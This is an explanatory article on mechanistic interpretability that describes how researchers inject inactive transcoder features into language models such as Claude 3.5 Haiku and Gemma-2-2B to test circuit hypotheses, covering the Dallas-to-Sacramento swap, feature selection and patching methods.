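# Injecting absent features to test circuit hypotheses in language models

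## What it means to switch on an absent feature

The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and switched on features for California, which had been inactive on this prompt. The model then completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

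The experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its output. Researchers in this field describe circuits, which are sets of internal parts that together produce a particular output, and explain how each part acts on the next. One way to test a proposed circuit is to edit the model's internal state while it runs, turning on a part that was off, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

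### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and handles much of the factual recall. Both add their results to the residual stream without overwriting it. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the token's starting representation and everything earlier components have added, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next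 token. One complete run from prompt to logits is called a forward pass.

Because the components only add, a researcher can also add something that no component produced. It is hard to know what to add, because a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

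### Features and how they become active

If concepts correspond to directions, a second, smaller network can learn a list of those directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them by rebuilding the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction or unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so unlike an autoencoder's features, which describe a state, its features describe a step of computation.

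The Dallas experiment used a cross-layer transcoder, a version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features that a researcher has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer.

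Each feature in such a dictionary has an encoder vector *e*. The transcoder takes the dot product of *e* and the residual stream *x* to get the pre-activation *h* = *e* · *x*, which measures how strongly the stream points in the feature's direction. If *h* is above a threshold *θ* learned in training, the feature's activation *a* equals *h*; otherwise *a* is zero. The feature also has a decoder vector *d* for each layer it writes to, and contributes *a* × *d* to the reconstructed MLP output there.

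An absent, or inactive, feature is one whose activation is zero at the relevant token of the prompt under study. Because activations below a threshold are set to zero, a feature that nearly activated and a feature with no connection to the prompt get the same value.

Almost all features are absent on any given token. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and an average of 235 of them, or about one in 128,000, are active on each token. Even this dictionary is incomplete, and its reconstructions of the MLP outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%.

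Researchers name features by looking at the passages that activate them most and the output tokens they promote. These names are rough and can mislead about what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?" and that both appear, on the usual evidence, to be about the colour green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change it. The second feature turned out to represent green as a hexadecimal colour code, and inhibiting it did change the model's answer when the question was about the hex value. A feature can therefore be active and aptly named without contributing to a particular output.

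### The replacement model and the attribution graph

Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but has readable features instead of neurons. When it runs on its own, it diverges from the original because errors at one layer feed into the next. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases.

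To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They copy the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (numbers that rescale the residual stream) from the original model's run on that prompt, and hold them fixed. At each layer, they also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as error nodes. These nodes influence later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original's activations and logits on that one prompt, though it may compute them by a different mechanism.

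An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model's computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature to a target has the value *A* = *a* × *w*, where *a* is the source's activation and *w* is the weight of the connection between them. With attention and normalisation fixed, the pre-activation of any feature is the sum of the values of its incoming edges. The core of the method comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which combined the attributions along many paths into one graph.

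The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. They then group the remaining nodes by hand into supernodes. A supernode is a set of features with related meanings and roles, which the researcher handles as one unit. In the Dallas graph, a "Dallas" supernode feeds a "Texas" supernode, the word "capital" feeds a "say a capital" supernode, and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". The graph also has shortcuts, including connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. The grouping involves judgement. For example, one of the Texas features responds mainly to law and government in the state, and it belongs in the supernode only because its connection to Texas is what matters on this prompt.

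All of this describes the replacement model, so the claims need to be tested in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each supernode of the Dallas graph in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, consistent with the graph. Clear cases like this one are selected examples, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

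### Why the graph leaves out absent features

The California features do not appear in the Dallas graph because their activation *a* is zero, which makes every outgoing edge *a* × *w* zero too. The graph shows contributions to the output, and an absent feature contributes nothing. Including absent features would also make the graph useless, with 30 million candidate nodes at every token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which later applied the method to an open model that handles images and text, also includes only active features as nodes.

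A feature can be inactive because other features suppress it. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +3 from one group of features and −2.5 from another. Its pre-activation is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so its activation is zero. Without the negative input, its activation would be 3. This suppression may be essential to what the model does next.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of this. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that come on by default when a user asks a question and push the model towards an apology. Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are inactive or weak, and by default a graph does not show the inactive ones. A researcher who already suspects a particular absent feature can add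 it to the graph and trace its inputs, but this gives up some of the method's main appeal, the ability to explore a graph without starting from a hypothesis.

Tracing the inputs shows why the feature stayed off, but not what it would have done if it had been on. Researchers usually test a feature's importance by setting it to zero and seeing what stops working. This feature is already at zero, so the remaining option is to turn it on.

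### Injection, clamping, inhibition and swap

An injection is an edit that gives an absent feature a positive activation during a forward pass. It usually involves an original prompt, whose output the researcher wants to explain, and a source prompt, on which the feature is naturally active. For the California features, the source prompt was the original sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The strength of an injection is the injected activation divided by the feature's activation on the source prompt, so a strength of 1 copies the natural level.

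Clamping is a broader term for fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value, which may be higher or lower than the one the model would have computed. Inhibition reduces an active feature to zero or to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often need negative multiples to change the output meaningfully. A swap inhibits an active feature and injects an absent counterpart in the same run, as in the Dallas experiment.

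Injection means activating a feature that was inactive, so amplifying an already active feature does not count. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) amplified active features in the open Qwen-3 models. They used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" is to follow. Where a model got the article wrong, they raised the active features for the planned word to five times their usual level, and the models became much better at producing "an". In an injection, there is no existing signal to amplify, so the researcher has to decide which feature to activate, at which token and layers, and how strongly.

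Injection also resembles steering, in which developers push a model's activations in some direction to change its behaviour. The edit can be identical, but the standard of success differs. Someone who steers a model towards refusing dangerous requests wants refusals and does not much care how the push produces them. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only or complete way the model represents it. In a circuit test, a change in behaviour is evidence only to the extent that the hypothesis predicted it. Researchers have to make the prediction before the injection, and it should cover downstream features as well as the output word. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly fixed their feature labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of any intervention.

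### Three claims an injection may support

Researchers can cite a successful injection in support of claims of quite different kinds.

The most modest claim is that raising a feature from zero can move the output in a certain direction. Lindsey and colleagues took a feature for the word "green" from one poem, injected it at the end of the first line of another, and found that the model could compose a second line ending in "green". This claim corresponds roughly to what Barez and colleagues call sufficiency, meaning that activating the feature alone brings about the behaviour associated with its concept. For some purposes this is all a researcher needs, such as when auditing whether any internal state could cause a model to behave harmfully.

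To claim mediation is to claim that the model reaches its answer through an intermediate step. The Dallas swap tested such a claim. If the model first identifies a state and then looks up its capital, replacing the state should change the answer to the new state's capital. The swap tests the role of the Texas features, which were active all along. The California features are a tool for testing that role, and nobody suggests that the model answered "Austin" because they were absent. The claim also doesn't require the whole answer to depend on the intermediate step, since the graph contains shortcuts from Dallas to Austin too.

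The most ambitious claim is that a feature's absence explains the original output. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name, the model apologises and replies that it cannot tell. Lindsey and colleagues trace the apology to the "can't answer" features, which stay on because no active "known answer" features suppress them. The claim is that the model would have named a sport on the original prompt if the "known answer" features had been active, and that their inactivity, rather than some other difference between Batkin and a famous athlete, led to the apology.

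## Choosing which absent feature to inject

Nearly all of the 30 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku are inactive on any given token, so a researcher has almost 30 million candidates to inject at every position in the prompt. Most are irrelevant to the hypothesis. Switching on a feature for tax law in the Dallas prompt might well change the answer, but that would not be evidence about whether the model identifies the state first.

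A useful candidate is a feature that would have been active if the prompt had differed in the relevant way. Ameisen and colleagues call such features "counterfactually active". They found them by comparing pairs of prompts, and they also propose searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

### Contrastive prompt pairs

In a contrastive pair, the source prompt differs from the original prompt in one respect. The researcher runs the model on both and lists the features that are active on the source prompt but inactive on the original. This reduces millions of candidates to a few hundred per token at most. The source run also provides a natural activation level for each candidate, which the researcher can later use as a reference when setting the injection strength.

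Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They expect this strategy to be central to many circuit analyses. It is useful because researchers can start with a change to the prompt that should matter, without knowing in advance which feature matters.

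The change should be small because each extra difference between the prompts adds irrelevant candidate features. If a researcher paired the Dallas prompt with "What is Sacramento known for?", the list would contain California features, but also features for questions, reputations and the word "Sacramento". Keeping the rest of the sentence the same also makes it easier to see at which token to inject the feature.

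Changing even one word of a prompt usually produces more candidate features than the experiment needs. Lindsey and colleagues used prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To find replacements for the "small" features, they put "hot" in the English prompt and found many features that seemed to respond only to that word. They kept the ones with the highest graph influence, which measures how much a feature affects the output along all the paths in the attribution graph. When they substituted these features at the word for "small" in each language, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in that language. So the source prompt can be in a different language from the original, provided the features represent meaning and not spelling. They found the features for their antonym-to-synonym swap in a similar way.

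Running the candidates on several prompts of each kind before injecting any of them helps in choosing between them. A feature that is active for Oakland, Fresno and San Diego but inactive for Dallas, Houston and El Paso is a better candidate for "California" than one that is active for Oakland alone. Checking the original prompts matters too, because related features may already be active there. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) includes an example in its instructions for grouping features automatically, in which a Dallas graph contains features for surrounding Southern states as well as for Texas. A researcher who chose Louisiana as the counterpart might amplify features that were already active.

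### Features that are one ablation away

Contrastive pairs can only reveal differences that somebody thought to create. Ameisen and colleagues would like a method that doesn't require guessing these differences in advance, and suggest ablating features (setting them to zero) and recording which inactive features become active. In the earlier example, a negative input of −2.5 kept a feature below its threshold. If a single other feature supplied all of this input, ablating it would raise the suppressed feature's activation from zero to 3. The search would produce a list of features that were suppressed on this prompt.

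They present this as a possibility and report no results from it. The search could miss features because of redundancy. If two features each suppress a third strongly enough to keep it off, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the suppressed feature never appears on the list. The search would also tend to find different features from those in a contrastive pair. It would likely find the "can't answer" features, which recognition of Michael Jordan suppresses, but probably not the California features, which seem to be off on the Dallas prompt because they receive no input that would turn them on. The proposal is therefore better for testing whether a feature's absence explains an output than for testing an intermediate step.

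A related option is to compare pre-activations, which differ between inactive features even though their activations are all zero. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to diffusion models that generate images, traces the inputs to a feature's pre-activation because that sum stays informative when the feature is inactive. A transcoder already computes every pre-activation, so ranking inactive features by how close they came to their thresholds takes little extra compute. Explaining each near miss takes far more, since a single graph in *DifFRACT* requires up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one high-end processor. A near miss may also have nothing to do with the output.

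General statistics on which features are active together are of limited help in choosing a feature to inject. Researchers often filter the connections between features by keeping pairs that are frequently active at the same time. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, this discards pairs in which one feature consistently prevents the other from activating, where an absence matters most.

### The Dallas and Oakland swap

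To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies the state before its capital, Lindsey and colleagues needed a counterpart for the Texas features in the Dallas graph. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland", computed a second graph and grouped its features in the same way. The second graph had the same structure, with "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" in place of "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin".

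This gave the team three pairs of matching supernodes, and the choice of pair determined what the experiment would test. Exchanging the city features would be similar to editing the prompt, and exchanging the "say" features would insert the new answer directly. The team exchanged the state features because the hypothesis was that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

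The prompt doesn't mention California, and the team didn't change the features for "capital". If the model had only memorised that this sentence about Dallas ends in "Austin", swapping the Texas features for California ones should not have produced California's capital. The result is good evidence that the step of identifying the state contributes to the answer, but weaker evidence of how much, because the team chose both the features and the strength of the edit.

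Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with features for other places. When the injected features did not represent a U.S. state, larger injections were needed to change the output. The team suggests that such features fit less naturally into the circuit active on the original prompt. This is plausible, since the prompt asks about a state and the later features may respond mainly to states. But the evidence is only a few examples, and the transcoder may also capture those other places less completely. Either way, a counterpart from the same category as the original is the safer choice.

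### Swapping one entry of the addition table

Arithmetic allows a more exact choice of counterpart. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "lookup table" features, each covering one entry in the single-digit addition table. The "_6 + _9" feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues could map such features by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A natural counterpart is a feature with the same role but different digits, such as "_9 + _9", which should lead to an answer ending in 8.

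The team tried the exchange in a list of academic references, which contained no visible sum. The model had to predict the publication year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The "_6 + _9" feature was active at this point because the volume number ends in 6 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding, ends in 9. The model predicted 1995. When the team replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", it predicted 1998.

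Inhibiting the lookup feature alone changed the prediction, so the evidence for the proposed mechanism is the particular digit that appeared. That digit is unlikely to match the prediction by chance, but it can happen. On the plain sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6 without injecting anything, and the model answered 98, which has the ending that 9 + 9 would give. When they inhibited the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, not 92, which would have matched the ending of 6 + 6. They advise against reading much into such coincidences.

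### Replications on open models

Outside researchers cannot edit Claude's internal state, but they can repeat these experiments on models whose weights are public. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. To inject a feature, the user specifies its layer, its index, a token position and the value it should take. The library returns the new logits and the other features' new activations, so the user can check predictions about later steps in the circuit as well as the final word. It can inject any feature on any prompt, with or without a graph, so the user has to decide which feature to inject.

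Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas swap in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They found Texas features in the Dallas graph and California features in the Oakland graph, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to about 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely next word at 30%. The second most likely, at 11%, was "San", presumably the start of a city name such as San Francisco, so the injected features seem to have promoted Californian places in general, especially the capital.

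Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used coactivation instead of attribution graphs to choose features. They ran Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together across the tokens of a prompt. Removing features active on more than 1% of ordinary text left separate clusters, some of which corresponded to a country, a word or a relation such as "capital city". On a prompt asking for the capital of China, they set the China cluster to zero and amplified the Nigeria cluster, and the model answered "Abuja". When they replaced only the "capital city" cluster with the "language" cluster, it answered "Chinese". When they made both replacements, it answered "English", the official language of Nigeria.

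Swapping one country for another worked in 96% of cases across ten countries, compared with 75% for translated words and 48% for verbs. Deng and colleagues selected the clusters partly by hand. For countries, they picked the clusters whose removal changed the model's answers in the most sensible way, which makes the high success rate less surprising. It does count in the clusters' favour that the team tested them on questions worded differently from the prompts that had supplied the features.

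*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with 44,596 swaps on Gemma-2-2B. Its pipeline runs each feature in an attribution graph on four or five short probe prompts about the same concepts, then uses fixed rules to name the features and group those with the same name and role. Birardi and Paulo built a graph for each of the 50 U.S. states and tried to change the model's answer from each state's capital to every other state's. They succeeded for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs. Random features, matched to the chosen ones in number and layer, succeeded for 0.7%. Features picked only for their high influence in the graph succeeded for 4.2%, so high influence is not enough if the features do not represent the right concept.

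The 72.8% figure counts a pair as a success if any of seven feature combinations worked, while the 0.7% figure counts a pair as a success if any of three random sets worked. In both cases, the authors searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. The extra combinations somewhat inflate the success rate of the chosen features, but the best single combination, at one fixed strength, still succeeded for 43.6% of pairs.

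Birardi and Paulo compared the automatic groups with human ones. For the Dallas prompt, people had already sorted 21 features into five supernodes. Injecting features from these supernodes into prompts about the other 49 states changed the answer to "Austin" for 38 states. Features from the automatic groups did so for 40 states, and random features did so for none. The short, carefully chosen list therefore worked nearly as well as the automatic pipeline, which had sorted 458 features from the same graph.

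### Labels that are broader than the feature

A researcher who searches a dictionary's feature descriptions for "Spain" may not find the features that the model uses for Spain. Deng and colleagues report that no feature description in the clusters from their prompts about Spain mentioned the country. Some clusters for the word "beautiful" had descriptions about Scotland, and some for translation languages had descriptions about programming. Another language model had written these descriptions by summarising the passages that activate each feature. Deng and colleagues concluded that a keyword search could not reliably find matching clusters.

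A label can also be accurate but too broad. When Deng and colleagues injected the cluster for the verb "sink" and asked for a past tense, the model answered "sought" in one case and "slid" in another. They suggest that the cluster may represent words beginning with "s". Birardi and Paulo had a similar failure when they used a prompt about the founder of the company that makes Windows and injected features labelled as the company behind the Oculus headset. They expected the model to name that company's founder, Palmer Luckey, but the probability of "Palmer" stayed near zero while that of "Rift", the headset's name, rose to about 55%. They explain this result by proposing that the supposed company features represent the product, but caution that explanations of single cases like this one are only hypotheses.

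Even arithmetic features are easy to mislabel. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a "_6 + _9" feature represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow it in the text examples. The mistake would matter in a swap because "any sum ending in 5" is a result and "_6 + _9" is a step towards one, so they need different replacements. The team corrected the label by testing the feature on every two-digit sum, but most concepts can't be tested exhaustively.

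### Concepts that are split over many features

One concept often corresponds to several features, each covering some of the contexts where it appears. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. A "say during" feature taken from one source prompt may therefore be the wrong one for the original prompt.

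Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a general feature for U.S. cities might be active for all of them except New York and Los Angeles. If a researcher uses New York in the source prompt, the general feature will not be active and so will not become a candidate.

The usual remedy is to inject a supernode, a whole group of features, which works better than injecting only its strongest member. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature for each country, their success rate fell from 96% to 83%, so one feature was still often enough for a well-known country. For exchanges that changed both the country and the relation, the rate fell from 90% to 75%.

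Another response is to trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead of a learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, citing splitting and absorption among their reasons. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the output by steering them. For injection experiments, however, it is hard to say which neurons are absent because, as Hanna and colleagues note, neurons often have nonzero activations even when they do not seem to be doing anything.

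### Missing members of a group

A supernode may leave out features that belong in it. If an omitted feature should have been inhibited, it continues to push the model towards the old answer. If it should have been injected, the injection is weaker than it should be, and the researcher may compensate by injecting the other features more strongly.

Results from Patel and colleagues suggest how often this happens when a language model groups the features. They gave the language model descriptions of the features in 100 graphs for Gemma-2-2B, all for questions like the Dallas one, with either a state or a country as the middle step. The language model produced a group for the middle step in 97 cases. In two others it overlooked relevant features that were in the graph, and in the last the graph contained no such feature. These figures don't show whether the groups were complete. Patel and colleagues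 also found the method's labels too coarse for arithmetic, where a swap depends on telling "_6 + _9" from its neighbours. Their method ignores the layer and token position of each feature, both of which an injection requires.

### Output features that force the answer

"Say X" features, also called output features, promote a particular word and are most common in the later layers. Injecting one reliably makes the desired answer more likely, but it tests only the last step of the hypothesized circuit. For example, a "say Sacramento" feature promotes "Sacramento" whether or not the model has represented a state. Even for that last step, the result is nearly certain in advance, because the graph and the experiment both rely on the same fixed connection between the feature and the output.

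These features are not always easy to recognise. In the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo found a feature that activated most strongly on the word "is", which makes it look like a detector for that word. On the probe prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", and always just before the word "capital". It was a "say capital" feature, which they would not have seen from a single prompt.

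Their results also show how much including such features affects the outcome. Each question involves something named in the prompt, an intermediate step and an answer. They swapped the features for each part separately and in combination, all at the same strength. The table gives the share of pairs for which the new answer appeared.

| Features swapped | State capitals | Book authors | Company founders |
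|---|---|---|---|
| Item in the prompt (city, character, product) | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Intermediate step (state, book, company) | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| Answer (capital, author, founder) | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Intermediate step and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% |

Swapping the intermediate step and the answer together gave the best results in all three subjects, so that combination suits someone who only wants to change the output. For testing the intermediate step, the relevant results come from swapping that step alone, because the answer features include "say X" features for the new answer. By that measure, the evidence for an intermediate step is strong for books, moderate for states and weak for companies. Adding the features for the item in the prompt to the swap lowered the success rate every time, and for books it fell from 66.7% to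 5.6%.

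## Making the edit inside the model

Once a researcher has chosen a feature and a value for its activation, the edit itself takes one line of arithmetic. A transcoder splits an MLP's output into the contributions of the active features and an error that the features do not capture. To inject a feature, the researcher changes that feature's contribution and leaves everything else alone, including the error:

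*y*′ = *y* + (*a*′ − *a*) × *d*

Here *y* is the original MLP output, *y*′ the edited output, *a* the feature's original activation, *a*′ the chosen activation and *d* the feature's decoder vector. An absent feature has *a* = 0, so the researcher adds *a*′ × *d* to *y*.

Suppose an MLP's output is two numbers, (1.0, −0.5), and the absent feature's decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8). Injecting the feature at an activation of 4 adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), so the new output is (3.4, 2.7).

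A feature in a later layer has the encoder vector (0.5, 0.5) and a threshold of 2. In this simplified example, it reads only this MLP output. Before the edit, its pre-activation was 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so it was inactive. The edit raises this to 0.5 × 3.4 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 3.05, which is above the threshold, so the feature switches on.

Each unit of injected activation raises the later feature's pre-activation by 0.7. The later feature therefore stays off until the injected activation reaches 2.5, and then its activation jumps from zero to about 2. An attribution graph for the original prompt doesn't show this jump. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) explains that these graphs are linear estimates based on the features active before the intervention, and that an intervention can change which features are active. To predict the effects of an injection,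 a researcher also has to know which inactive features are close to their thresholds.

### Adding, clamping and replacing

In an additive edit, the researcher adds a fixed vector, such as (2.4, 3.2), regardless of the feature's current activation. In clamping, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value, such as 4, and uses the formula to calculate how much to add.

The two methods give the same result as long as the feature is inactive. They differ if it becomes active, perhaps because of another edit in an earlier layer or a new word in the text. If the feature reached 3 without the injection, adding 4 would bring it to 7, while clamping would hold it at 4. Clamping gives better control, but the additive edit is simpler because it doesn't require running the encoder.

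Many published interventions multiply a feature's activation by some factor. This works for inhibition but not for injection, because an absent feature has an activation of zero and any multiple of zero is zero. To inject a feature, the researcher has to set its activation to a specific value.

A cruder method replaces the MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction, including the injected feature. This loses the transcoder's reconstruction error. Suppose the transcoder had reconstructed the original output, (1.0, −0.5), as (0.8, −0.3). With the injected feature, full replacement gives (3.2, 2.9) instead of (3.4, 2.7). This difference is unrelated to the injected feature, but it still affects later layers.

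Over many layers, such differences can change the output without any injection. *DifFRACT* replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders. The new images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. If a feature had also been injected, its effect on these details would have been hard to separate from the effect of the replacement. Experiments with full replacement should therefore include a control run with the same replacement but no injection.

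### Which token to edit, and for how long

A feature is active at particular tokens, so the researcher has to choose where in the prompt to inject it. An injection can affect only its own token and later ones, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In a swap, researchers usually inject the new feature at the token where the original feature is active. For the Dallas swap in Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues edited the features at the word "Dallas". If the model splits an unusual name into several tokens, the positions in the original and source prompts may not line up, and the researcher has to match them by hand.

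The choice of token position can determine whether an injection works. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model followed with a line ending in "rabbit". They then inhibited the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected the "green" feature, testing this edit at one token at a time. The edit changed the probability of the final word only when made at the line break, which was also the only place where the features for the planned words were active in the original run. The test therefore supports a claim about where the model plans its rhyme as well as which features it uses.

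A forward pass produces only one new token, so for longer outputs the researcher also has to decide whether to keep applying the edit as the model writes. Hanna and colleagues kept applying it in a test with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma-2-2B normally continues in Spanish. They set the model's features for Spanish to −2 times their original value at every position except the start-of-text marker, and did the same for each new token. The model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

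A feature can also be injected at every token, but this tests a different claim from injecting it at a single token. If the researcher injects "green" only at the line break, the model has to carry the information through the rest of the line to end it with "green". With injection at every token, the last injection alone may produce the final "green", so the result would not be evidence of planning.

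### Features that write to several layers

The formula is enough for a per-layer transcoder, whose features each write to one MLP output. A cross-layer feature writes to several, so the researcher must also choose which layers to edit. Editing a single layer produces only part of the feature's effect. It also works better for some features in a supernode than for others, because they write to different layers.

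Alternatively, the researcher could add the feature's decoder vector for each layer as the model runs, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this may count the effect twice. The transcoder learned to reproduce each layer's MLP output, and layer 3's output may partly be a response to layer 2's. In that case, the feature's decoder vector for layer 3 already includes the response. If the researcher adds the layer 2 vector and lets the model run, the layer 3 MLP produces the response, and adding the layer 3 vector then adds it a second time.

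Suppose a feature writes 1 unit in some direction at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, for an intended total of 2. If the MLP in layer 3 adds half of the first unit again, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The excess grows quickly with more layers. If the feature also writes 1 unit at layer 4, and the MLP there adds half of the 2.5 units that reach it, the total is 2.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 4.75 instead of 3.

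### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by computing all the edited MLP outputs in advance. They call this constrained patching, and it has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt without an edit, and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers for the edit. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer.
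3. For each layer in the range, apply the formula to the recorded MLP output, using the feature's decoder vector for that layer.
4. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these new values.
5. Let the MLPs after the range compute their outputs as usual, and record the later features and the logits.

In the two-layer example, constrained patching gives the intended total of 2. The MLP in layer 3 cannot add its own half unit, because the researcher has set its output to the recorded value plus 1.

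The disadvantage is that nothing inside the patched range can respond properly to the injection. Suppose a researcher injects a feature from layer 1 and patches layers 1 to 5. A feature in layer 3 may change its activation in response, but the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 cannot change any further, so some or all of the effects of that change are lost. If the range covers the whole model, no MLP can respond, and the experiment does not test how the model would react to the feature. Ending the range early leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers.

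Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its "Analytics" features act mainly through other features, in layer 13 and beyond, that promote an "A" in the right place. The team therefore expected the effect of inhibiting "Analytics" to level off as the end of the range of edited layers approached layer 13, and to shrink as the range extended further, because the edit would then stop those later features from passing the effect on.

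Researchers have no standard rule for choosing the intervention layer. Hanna and colleagues patched layers 16 to 21 of Gemma-2-2B for the Dallas swap because this was late enough for all the edited features to have an effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one that gave the largest effect. Trying several layers makes a real connection easier to detect, but the reported effect is then the largest of several attempts. An effect that appears across a wide span of intervention layers is more convincing than one that appears at a single layer.

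### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets the features inside the range respond to the edit. After editing the first layer, the researcher recomputes the features that read from the next layer and uses their new activations to compute that layer's MLP output. The researcher repeats this up to the end of the range, then puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. For example, an injected feature in layer 1 might activate two features in layer 2, which might activate others in layer 3.

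Inside the range, however, the transcoder's features, not the model's own MLPs, respond to the injection. The result therefore depends on how well the transcoder imitates the model in the altered state. Each round of encoding and decoding also adds some error, which carries into the next round. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking the connections in a graph because its edit is more precise.

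Hanna and colleagues' library uses iterative patching by default, but they chose its constrained patching option for the Dallas swap. Injecting the same feature at the same strength could give different results under the two methods, so a report of an injection should name the method and the range of layers as well as the feature and its activation.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention pattern determines how much information each token takes from each earlier token. In their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues keep these patterns as they were in the unedited run, but the information that attention moves can still change. If a researcher replaces Texas with California at the word "Dallas", later tokens take as much information from "Dallas" as before, but they now receive information about California.

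Freezing the attention patterns affects every circuit that spans more than one token because, as an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out, features at different positions can influence each other only through attention. It excludes any effect the injected feature would have had on which tokens the model attends to. It also limits where an injection can work, because information injected at a token will hardly reach later tokens that gave it little attention in the original run.

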